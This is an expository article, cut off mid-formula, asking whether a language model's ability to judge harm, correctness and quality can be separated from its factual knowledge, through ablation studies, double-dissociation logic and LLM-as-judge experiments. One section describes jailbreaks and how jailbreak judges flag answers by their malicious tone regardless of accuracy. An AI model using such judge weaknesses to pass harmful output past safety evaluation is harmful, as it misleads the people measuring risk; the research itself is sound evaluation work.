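# Can a language model's ability to evaluate be separated from what it knows?

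## Knowledge, evaluation, and what it takes to show that they are separate

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and can then write, answer questions and carry out instructions. Developers also use these models to judge text. An LLM judge grades or compares the outputs of other models, so that a laboratory can score thousands of answers without paying people to read them. A safety filter is a classifier, often itself a language model, that decides whether to block a request or a reply. Both jobs seem to require something other than a store of facts, because the model has to judge text that someone else produced. It matters in practice whether knowledge and the ability to evaluate are distinct enough inside the network that an engineer could remove one and leave the other, because one proposed safety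 measure is to strip a model of dangerous knowledge, and the stripped model may still have to recognise danger.

Two examples help define the terms. In the first, a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and how to get the gas into a neighbour's flat. In the second, a student answers an exam question about the capital of Australia with a well-written paragraph on how Sydney became the capital.

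Knowledge here means facts that a model can recall or use without finding them in the prompt, such as which cleaning products react or that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Evaluation means a verdict on a particular request or answer, such as that the request is harmful or the answer is wrong. Acting on an evaluation means doing what should follow from it, such as refusing the request or withholding the mark. A chatbot that knows no chemistry could still object to the request about cleaning products because it mentions the neighbour's flat. But if the user asks only whether the two products would make a stronger cleaner together, recognising the danger requires knowing that they react. A model may also reach the right verdict and comply anyway. A grader with the answer key does not need to know the capital of Australia, so an experiment that puts the correct answer in the prompt tests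 evaluation without requiring the model to have that knowledge.

The verdicts at issue concern harm, correctness and quality. The student's paragraph is wrong but well written, so one text can do badly on correctness and well on quality. Judging correctness depends most directly on facts, which is why *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the test case for comparing how well models answer with how well they judge. Judging harm requires factual knowledge for some requests and hardly any for others. Judging quality requires little for grammar or flow, but a good deal for a summary of a medical trial.

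Psychologists draw a related distinction in the study of metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, divide it into monitoring, which produces judgements such as "I am probably wrong", and control, which uses those judgements to change course. Monitoring corresponds to evaluation and control to acting on it, except that metacognition covers only judgements of one's own performance. There is experimental evidence that language models act on such judgements. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers artificially raised the models' internal signal of confidence and the models abstained less often; when they lowered it, the models abstained more often. The models' stated confidence also predicted when they would abstain, although it distinguished right answers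 from wrong ones less well than the confidence implied by their output probabilities. A model can act consistently on poor judgements, so measuring only its refusals or abstentions does not measure its ability to evaluate.

### Parts of the network and ways to interfere with them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, so the vector at the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*,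 describe the role of MLPs as contested: some researchers treat them as a memory for facts, and others find that they do something quite different. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

Because the stream is a vector, a researcher can look for a direction, meaning a line in the vector's space along which one property varies. If harmful requests tend to lie further along some line than harmless ones, that line is a candidate direction for harm. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses it by steering, which means adding some amount of the direction to the stream while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

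Ablation removes a component's output, most crudely by setting it to zero. Hanna and colleagues give good reasons to distrust this method. Components seldom output zero normally, so zeroing one can push the rest of the network into states that did not occur in training, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Some neurons also carry values up to twenty times larger than others in their layer, and disturbing them severely harms performance whatever the task. Replacing an output with its average over many prompts disrupts the network less. Patching replaces it with the same component's output on another prompt. For example, a model given "The keys on the cabinet" should prefer "are" as the next word. The researcher overwrites one attention head's output with its output from "The key on the cabinet" and checks whether the preference shifts towards "is".

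Such experiments identify components that a task needs, but a task may need many more than the experimenter happened to hit. A circuit has to pass a harder test. It is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task when activity from the wrong prompt replaces everything outside the set. Hanna and colleagues score this as faithfulness,

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0),

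where m is the intact model's score on the task, m_0 its score with everything corrupted, and m_C its score with only the circuit left intact. If those are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.78, F is 0.68 divided by 0.80, or 0.85.

### What a lesion can show

Neuropsychologists infer how the healthy mind is organised from which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares. Researchers who study language models by disabling parts of them have borrowed this method, and they face the same difficulties. The scores below are for a hypothetical model that takes a test of factual knowledge and a test of judgement, first intact and then after two different ablations.

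| | Knowledge | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 85 |
| Lesion A | 78 | 55 |
| Lesion B | 50 | 83 |

Lesion A causes a dissociation, meaning that it harms one ability much more than the other. Both tests may rely on the same parts of the network, with the judgement test more easily disrupted by damage, so the dissociation doesn't show that the lesion hit a part of the network used for judging. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a damaged knee, which can stop someone running but leave their walking normal, even though walking also depends on the knee. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such cases resource artefacts. His example, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, and who is unlikely to have lost a special system for rare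 words.

Lesion B rules out that explanation. If both scores depended on a single resource, and neither score ever rose when the resource fell, then lesion B's lower knowledge score (50, against 78 for lesion A) would mean that it left less of the resource than lesion A did. But its higher judgement score (83, against 55 for lesion A) would mean that it left more, which is a contradiction. Together, the two lesions form a double dissociation.

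This works only if the scores cross, meaning that each lesion leaves a higher score than the other on one of the two tests. Suppose lesion C leaves knowledge at 40 and judgement at 50. The model does better at knowledge than at judgement after lesion A, and better at judgement than at knowledge after lesion C, which looks like a reversal. But both scores are lower after C than after A, so a greater loss of a single resource explains both results. Davies shows that this pattern meets some standard definitions of double dissociation.

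Equal drops in score can also be unequal losses of ability, because guessing scores higher on some tests than on others. If the judgement test is a yes-or-no test, guessing scores 50, and lesion A has removed 30 of the model's 35 points above guessing. If the knowledge test has four options, guessing scores 25, and lesion B has removed 30 of 55. There is no rule for deciding which scale is right. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested whether comprehension and production suffer differently when one attention head, attention sublayer or MLP sublayer is ablated at a time. The researchers scored both abilities on graded scales and controlled for the severity of each lesion by how far it shifted the model's next-word predictions. They still withdrew two of their measures, one because nothing fixed its scale and the other because the two scores shared a term that explained the result.

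A random control tests whether any damage of this size would have had the same effect. If lesion A switched off ten MLPs, the experimenter switches off ten other MLPs chosen at random instead, and repeats this with several random draws. If the random lesions also leave knowledge near 78 and judgement near 55, the effect is not specific to the components that lesion A removed. If they leave judgement at 84, the damage is specific to those components. The control has to match the lesion in the kind of component as well as the number. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports reliable differences between damage to attention and damage to MLPs, and symptoms that vary with the depth of the damaged layer. Ten random attention heads are therefore a poor match for ten MLPs, and ten early MLPs may be a poor match for ten late ones.

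Random lesions can also be too destructive to be a useful control. Once a randomly lesioned model has fallen to the guessing score of 25 on a four-option test, further damage no longer shows in its score. This is called the floor effect. A targeted lesion that lowers knowledge from 80 to 48 does less harm than such a control, but it still removes 32 of the model's 55 points above guessing, so it spares knowledge only in a weak sense. In a study of the components behind LLM judging by Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, random removals left one model averaging between 20 and 23 per cent on four-option questions.

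### Double dissociations in a single system

Even if an experiment's scores cross, with matched controls and no floor effects, the result would not prove that the network has separate components for evaluation and knowledge. The reason comes from connectionist neuropsychology, which studies brain damage by damaging small artificial networks. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage could cause a disproportionate loss of abstract words or of concrete words, which neuropsychologists would interpret as evidence of two separate stores, even though the network had no separable component for either.

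In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan explain that concrete words had more features of meaning in the network than abstract ones. Concrete words could therefore make better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back among the units for meaning, and relied less on the forward connections from spelling. Damage to the forward connections hurt mainly abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones hurt mainly concrete words. Malharin and colleagues add that in Plaut's simulations random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They then built a simpler network, trained ten versions of it on 80 words, and made ten copies of each to obtain a hundred simulated patients. Random damage to the connections between spelling and meaning gave some patients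 a worse deficit for abstract words and others a worse deficit for concrete ones. Damage to the recurrent connections produced only concrete deficits, so even this simpler network had developed some division of labour.

McClelland and Lupyan found a full crossing in a network they trained to form English past tenses. The intact network got every regular and irregular verb right. With 80 per cent of its connections missing from the start of training, it got 75 per cent of regular verbs right and 22 per cent of irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of cases, to imitate a child who cannot hear it, the network got 38 per cent of regular verbs right and 97 per cent of irregular ones. The argument from the invented table correctly rules out a single resource here, but it does not rule out a single system in which two tasks draw on several resources in different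 proportions.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes this warning. He argues that damage to a fully distributed network yields only single dissociations, in which regular items survive better than irregular ones, unless the network is so small that single neurons act as modules. He regards his disagreement with Plaut as more about terminology than results, which is fair to the extent that Plaut's two pathways could count as parts. But Bullinaria also obtained a strong double dissociation from global damage to a network without modules, by comparing frequent irregular items with rare regular ones. This result is perhaps more useful for language models. If a judgement test uses everyday sentences and a knowledge test uses obscure facts, the two may dissociate because the training text contained more of one kind of material than the other.

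Davies sensibly concludes that a double dissociation makes some explanations more likely than others but does not prove that there are separate modules. The dissociation is enough, whatever its cause, for someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of chemistry and keep its ability to spot a dangerous request, but much more evidence is needed to claim that the model has a faculty of judgement.

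### Circuits for language and a lesion in people

Hanna and colleagues looked for that extra evidence on a related question, and their results show how much the answer can depend on the measure. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. The researchers asked whether language models have a similar split between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to do things. They tested five models with two to eight billion parameters on five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming the capital of France. For each task, they ranked a model's connections by estimated importance and used the ranking to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits contained,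 on average, between 0.7 and 3 per cent of a model's connections.

Hanna and colleagues first compared circuits by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. If formal competence had its own circuits, they should overlap heavily with each other and barely with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, which is almost no difference. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. Clustering the tasks by this measure put all the formal ones together, and the split also appeared when they repeated the analysis on whole components and on single neurons. They give faithfulness real weight because it reflects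 how much each connection matters, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. The separation is still weak, since even within its own group a circuit typically recovers little more than a tenth of another task's performance.

None of the ten tasks requires a verdict, but two results are still relevant to knowledge and evaluation. Recalling capitals, the only test of plain factual knowledge, clustered apart from both groups. Every circuit also included every MLP in the model, so ablating several MLPs is likely to hurt almost any ability. This is another reason to require a matched random control before concluding that such an ablation had a specific effect.

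In people, damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can impair evaluation while sparing performance. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients with this damage, eleven with temporal lobe damage and nineteen healthy volunteers. In one task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. In the other, they studied a list of fifty words and then chose which word in each pair had been on the list. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

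The measure is the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ is how well a person tells the two options apart, and meta-d′ is how well the person's confidence separates their right choices from their wrong ones, in the same units. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as it could be, given how well the person does the task. Dividing by d′ corrects for differences in performance that would distort a simpler comparison.

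On the dot task, the prefrontal patients chose correctly 65.9 per cent of the time and the healthy volunteers 64.6 per cent. The procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone near that level, so the similar scores mean little by themselves, but the groups' final difficulty levels did not differ significantly either. Average confidence was also similar. However, the ratio was 0.46 for the patients and 0.88 for the volunteers, so the patients' confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. On the word task, the patients' ratio was 1.04, close to the volunteers' 1.09.

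Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that this is lesion A without lesion B. Judging one's own perception might just be more taxing than judging one's own memory, and a double dissociation is still needed. The study also had only seven patients, and their lesions extended into neighbouring regions. Still, it makes it plausible that a brain can lose the ability to evaluate one kind of thing and keep the ability to evaluate another.

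### Three answers

One view is that evaluation is a separate faculty in language models. Feldhus and colleagues take this view when they describe the shared components behind a model's ratings as "a specialized sub-system". On this view, both lesions in the invented table should be possible, whatever the model is judging.

Another view is that evaluation is applied knowledge. Lin and colleagues start from the premise that answering and judging rely on the same underlying knowledge. Across eleven models, they found that judges did better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. But their results also complicate the premise, since the two abilities were only weakly correlated, mainly because the judges' accuracy depended so much on the answers they were judging. Lesion A is compatible with this view, because using a fact may take more steps than recalling it. Lesion B is harder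 to explain, because a model that has lost the facts should also lose the ability to judge, provided that both tests draw on the same facts.

The answer may instead depend on the kind of evaluation. Fleming and colleagues interpret their patients' results this way, and Liu and colleagues list the question as unsettled for language models. If the kind of evaluation does matter, an intervention that erased the model's knowledge of Canberra could leave it guessing whether the student's answer deserves the mark, but still fully able to tell that the paragraph about Sydney is well written.

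## Can a model grade questions it cannot answer?

If evaluation is applied knowledge, a judge should do badly on questions it cannot answer itself. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, by having a model answer a set of questions and then mark other models' answers to the same set. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, mainly on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year lease on telephones would appear in a company's accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They first had to correct 15 of those 40 reference answers, including one that gave the area of a triangle as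 zero when it was 3.

Six models from 2024, ranging from a small version of Gemma 2 to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses and failed any with an error in any part. The researchers set aside the 14 per cent on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. The annotators had already marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could score each judge separately on the questions it had answered correctly and the questions it had got wrong.

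Their measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same proportion of passes at random. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, provides figures for an example. An LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3 per cent of answers. The judge passed 62.1 per cent of them and the humans 72.0 per cent, so at random they would both pass 44.7 per cent and both fail 10.6 per cent, which makes p_e 0.553. Kappa is therefore 0.330 divided by 0.447, or 0.74. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

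The table gives each judge's kappa with the annotators when the judge graded one response at a time, as reported in the April 2026 revision of *No Free Labels*.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it missed, no reference | Questions it missed, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
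| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the annotators on questions it had answered incorrectly itself, though only slightly less for Yi, which judged poorly throughout. Part of the drop could come from the statistic, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A judge that gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are right and 0.59 if nine in ten are. The last two columns avoid this problem because they cover the same responses to the same questions, and only the prompt differs. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when the prompt included a correct answer. Its low kappa without a reference therefore came from lacking the correct answer, not from unusually hard responses or an inability to compare the two.

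Having a reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with a human-written reference, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.47 without one. Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the references to be wrong but look similar. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' combined kappa was 0.69 with the right reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong one. The prompt said that the reference was always correct, so some of this effect comes from the judges following instructions. A few judges still went against a wrong reference and marked the response correctly.

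People can also mark answers to questions they could not have answered themselves. Two of the researchers behind *Beyond Case Law* marked the legal answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. They had the official answer and the relevant documents, and the task required no specialist legal training. Other verdicts can be reached without a reference answer because everything relevant is in the text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), an LLM judge read 100 pieces of mathematical reasoning and decided whether the writer was mostly trying to solve the problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge could do this without knowing whether the problem was solvable. Its kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, and theirs with each other was 0.96.

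### A judge that compares answers

A simple model shows how much a judge loses by not knowing the answers. Suppose that the judge works out its own answer to each question and passes the candidate, meaning the model it is marking, only if the two answers match. Let p be the chance that the judge's answer is right, q the chance that the candidate's is right, and s the chance that two wrong answers are the same. The judge's verdict is then correct with probability

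p + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s).

When the judge's own answer is right, comparing the candidate's answer with it always gives the correct verdict. When the judge's answer is wrong, its verdict is correct only if the candidate is wrong in a different way, because it fails every right answer and passes any wrong answer that repeats its mistake. With q at 0.7 and s at 0.3, the judge's accuracy on the questions it misses is 0.3 times 0.7, or 0.21, which is much worse than tossing a coin. Overall, a judge that knows 90 per cent of the answers is correct 92 per cent of the time, and one that knows 60 per cent is correct 68 per cent of the time.

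The formula assumes that the judge and the candidate make mistakes independently, but both tend to get hard questions wrong. If the candidate gets only 30 per cent right on the questions that the judge misses, the judge's grading accuracy on those questions rises to 0.49. Accuracy rises because the judge still marks nearly every answer wrong and more of those answers are now wrong, not because the judge has become better at recognising errors.

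Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which raises s. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with another model that rated text against set criteria. That model was confident and wrong on 84 ratings, and the median of the three judges gave the same wrong rating on 73 of them. Some of these matches are coincidence because a rating scale has few levels, and confident errors are probably the most likely to be shared. Still, if s were 73/84, the judge's accuracy on the questions it misses would fall from 0.21 to 0.04.

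A judge that marks its own work is an extreme case, since it is likely to make the same mistake twice. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, especially if they had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference. They call this self-preference, a bias towards one's own output. The formula suggests that some of this effect would occur even without favouritism.

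A single error rate also cannot describe such a judge, because it makes no mistakes on questions it can answer, but on the others it fails every right answer and passes a share s of the wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for a judge's rates of true and false passes when estimating a candidate's score. The method lets these rates vary between groups of outputs, because estimates go wrong when a judge is more reliable on some groups than on others. The problem grows as the candidate gets better. A flawless candidate would score only 60 per cent from a judge that knew 60 per cent of the answers, which is a difficulty for any plan to have weaker models oversee stronger ones.

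Real judges do somewhat better than the formula allows. A judge that only compared responses with its own answer would never pass a right answer to a question it had missed, so its kappa on those questions could not exceed zero. Four of the five judges in *No Free Labels* scored above zero by more than the margin of error. Two features of the study could explain this. Each judge answered a question once as a candidate, but as a judge it reasoned through the question five times and gave the majority verdict, so it may have found the right answer on a later attempt. The annotators also marked a response wrong for a single bad step, so a judge counted as missing a question may still have reached the right final answer.

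In another test, each judge received its own earlier answer as the reference, which makes it work more like the formula. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong response, this raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had missed. A judge that only compared responses with its own answer would show both changes, but its kappa on missed questions would not be above zero. When judges marked one response at a time, the changes were less consistent. It seems likely that judges mostly compare, but can sometimes recognise a right answer that they failed to produce.

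### When checking is easier than answering

An answer is easier to check than to find when it comes with its own evidence. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. A reader can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before without being able to come up with the steps. If a programmer has written good tests, a judge can run code against them without being able to write the code. In such cases a model could be a much better judge than its own answers would suggest.

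A reader who doesn't already know the capital of Australia can't tell from the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" whether it is true. Answers to many of the finance questions can be partly checked without prior knowledge. In the lease question, the payments come to $21,000 over two years, so nine months of the lease cost $7,875. A judge can redo that calculation, and might spot an error in it without using the components that do arithmetic. But it has to know that IFRS 16 lets a company spread the payments like this for a low-value asset.

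Even with bare facts, models can recognise more than they can recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then scored how well a model ranked the answers:

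K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

The researchers compared several ways of scoring an answer, including the probability that the model would generate it and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct. They also trained a probe on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

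One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the true-or-false question five, and the probe all eight.

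The true-or-false question scored higher than generation probability for every model and every type of fact. This comparison matters most for LLM judges because it sets a model's verdicts against its own answers. The probe did better still, with an average K 40 per cent higher than the best score from output probabilities, although the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

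When the researchers used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the samples. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports a bigger gap by a looser measure. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B's first choice was right 17.2 per cent of the time, but its top five choices included the right answer 57.9 per cent of the time. Any model that can narrow down the options will do better with five guesses than with one, so this is weaker evidence that the model held the fact.

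Hidden knowledge does not show that a model can judge without knowing. The word "Volvo" in the question about the B58 was a hint, but the researchers chose types of fact that are hard to guess, so good rankings across the whole set had to come mostly from what the models had learned. The experiment does undermine the assumption that a model lacks a fact because it gives the wrong answer. The judges in *No Free Labels* may have known the answers to some of the questions they missed, which would help to explain why their kappas were above zero. Recall and recognition could be two ways of getting at the same stored fact, one of which works more often.

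### When models wrote better than they chose

An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), found the opposite pattern. It hypothesised that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that people need to produce it. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and common-sense reasoning. Each task had two versions. In one, the models wrote responses, and crowd workers judged whether these and the human-written responses from each dataset were correct. In the other, the models and the crowd workers tried to choose the right response from a list. At least one of the models beat the humans at writing but lost to them at choosing on ten of the tasks, and both models did so on seven.

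The gap widened when the wrong answers were harder to rule out. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high. Models also sometimes gave wrong answers to questions about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

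However, the two versions of a task require different things. An article can be summarised acceptably in many ways, and a writer needs only one of them. Someone choosing between summaries has to notice what is wrong with each one they reject, including subtle errors. So a model can be better at writing than at choosing even when its understanding of the article is the same in both tasks, just as it can be better at recognising a fact than at recalling it. The hypothesis is also about models relative to people, so it does not require a model to score lower at choosing than at writing.

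Judges newer than GPT-4 do well on average. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified answers as accurate or inaccurate with about 97 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy was 62 and 70 per cent on items that the benchmark classes as ambiguous. Longer reasoning did not help with the ambiguous items. Across the judges, accuracy on them was 64.2 per cent at the default effort and 64.5 per cent at low effort. The weakness with close calls therefore persists in newer models, although ambiguous items and subtly false summaries are hard for somewhat different reasons.

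Missing information also makes judges less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well three judges found errors in text with and without the source that the text should agree with. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are flagged, rose from 0.19, 0.19 and 0.22 without the source to 0.34, 0.38 and 0.48 with it. The improvement is consistent with the effect of references in *No Free Labels*, but the judges still did poorly with the source, so missing information was not their only problem.

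### Judging the wrong property

A judge can also have all the facts it needs but answer a less useful question. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, to explain why a set of rules had led to a request being refused. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too much in savings and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. An explanation that mentions only the savings is true, but a family that acts on it by spending the savings and applying again will be refused again.

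When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, judges passed nearly every explanation, including those that would leave the applicant no better off. A strong judge identified the useless explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. Of nearly 18,000 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37 per cent would have led to another refusal if the applicant had acted on them. The judges that passed these made no factual mistake, so this is hardly a failure of knowledge. A poor judging score may therefore reflect the question in the prompt rather than the judge's ability.

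The same problem affects verdicts about harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and researchers commonly use an LLM judge to decide whether one has worked. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, suspected that many apparent successes contained nothing that would help a criminal. They first tested what four models knew about three areas of serious crime. The models answered between 46 and 62 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, where an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in all three orderings of the options. Yet jailbreaks succeeded on nearly every request in a standard test. Yan and colleagues stress this mismatch between how much the models know and how often they comply.

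Their experiment on judges is more relevant to evaluation. They wrote 50 harmful questions with accurate answers, then replaced more and more of the facts with false ones while keeping the malicious tone. The same four models judged the results using five published sets of instructions for detecting jailbreaks. With every fact replaced, GPT-4o still flagged between 60 and 100 per cent of the answers, depending on the instructions. Under one set of instructions, all four models flagged at least 98 per cent.

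The judges were evidently reacting to the tone. Flagging a useless answer because it sounds menacing is a mistake if the goal is to measure how much real danger a jailbreak creates, but someone who runs a chatbot may want to block the answer anyway. A judge that relies on tone needs little knowledge of the subject, and it might well keep flagging such answers if it lost that knowledge. It would probably also miss a dangerous answer written in a neutral tone. The experiment does not test either prediction, because the researchers changed the text but not the models' knowledge.

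The instructions also made a large difference here. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged none of the false answers under one set of instructions and all of them under another. A low rate of false alarms under the first set would not show that the model was checking the facts, since a judge that seldom flags anything also raises few false alarms.

### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

The gap between the first two columns of the *No Free Labels* table could arise even if answering and judging share no mechanism, because some questions are harder than others for any mechanism. Suppose that a model uses entirely separate components to answer questions and to judge answers, and that half of the questions are about familiar topics and half about obscure ones. The model answers 90 per cent of the familiar questions and 30 per cent of the obscure ones correctly. It judges answers correctly on 90 per cent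 of the familiar questions and 60 per cent of the obscure ones. Three-quarters of the questions it answers correctly are familiar, so it judges 82.5 per cent of that group correctly. Only one in eight of the questions it misses is familiar, so it judges about 64 per cent of that group correctly, which leaves a gap of almost 19 points.

A weak correlation between answering and judging is also poor evidence that the two rely on separate mechanisms. A model can reject Paris as the capital of Australia without knowing which Australian city is the capital. If a test contains many such wrong answers, the model will judge well even on questions it answers badly, while using the same stored facts for both tasks. This is one possible explanation for the weak correlation that Lin and colleagues found.

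Comparing only questions of equal difficulty would help if there were an independent measure of difficulty. Human ratings are a poor substitute. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that panels of people and panels of LLM judges could agree about the quality of summaries but disagree about which summaries were hard to judge.

Comparisons between whole tests are even weaker evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test for Poland's public procurement appeals body, where the examiners expected more than 90. Another language model graded the exam, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The study found both imperfect legal knowledge and unreliable legal grading, but the totals don't show whether a particular bad mark resulted from a particular missing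 fact.

The experiments with references are better evidence because they keep the question and the response fixed and change only the information available to the judge. They show that a judge often misjudges correctness because it doesn't know the answer, but can sometimes still compare two answers without that knowledge. They cannot show whether the network uses the same components to recall facts and reach verdicts, because they didn't interfere with either process. To find out, researchers have to disable parts of the network and see which ability gets worse.

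## Removing the components that rate quality

Feldhus and colleagues identified the components that models use to rate text, switched them off, and measured how much factual knowledge remained. This is the most direct test of the question so far. They tested five models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is, how consistent a hypothesis is with a premise, how similar two sentences are in meaning, how helpful a chatbot's response is, and how positive a Yelp review is.

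The researchers started with the problem that an LLM judge can contradict itself when the question changes form. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers suspected that a model forms a single judgement and then uses separate components to turn it into a number or a word.

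### From ratings to a circuit

To find the components, they paired texts that deserve opposite ratings, such as a five-star and a one-star review, and put each into the same prompt template. The two prompts in a pair had to have the same number of tokens, so that activity at each position in one could replace activity at the same position in the other. This requirement left 145 to 500 pairs per task. In each pair, one prompt served as the clean version and the other as the corrupted version.

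They measured the model's response by its expected rating,

EV = Σ r · P(r),

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives to the rating r. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.4 and 5 a probability of 0.1, its most likely answer is 3 but its expected rating is 3.6. The expected rating therefore picks up changes that are too small to alter the printed digit.

Next, they scored every connection between components. A connection runs from a sender, such as an MLP, to a later component that reads the sender's output. The score estimates how much the expected rating on the corrupted prompt would change if the connection carried the sender's output from the clean prompt instead:

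score = m × (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R.

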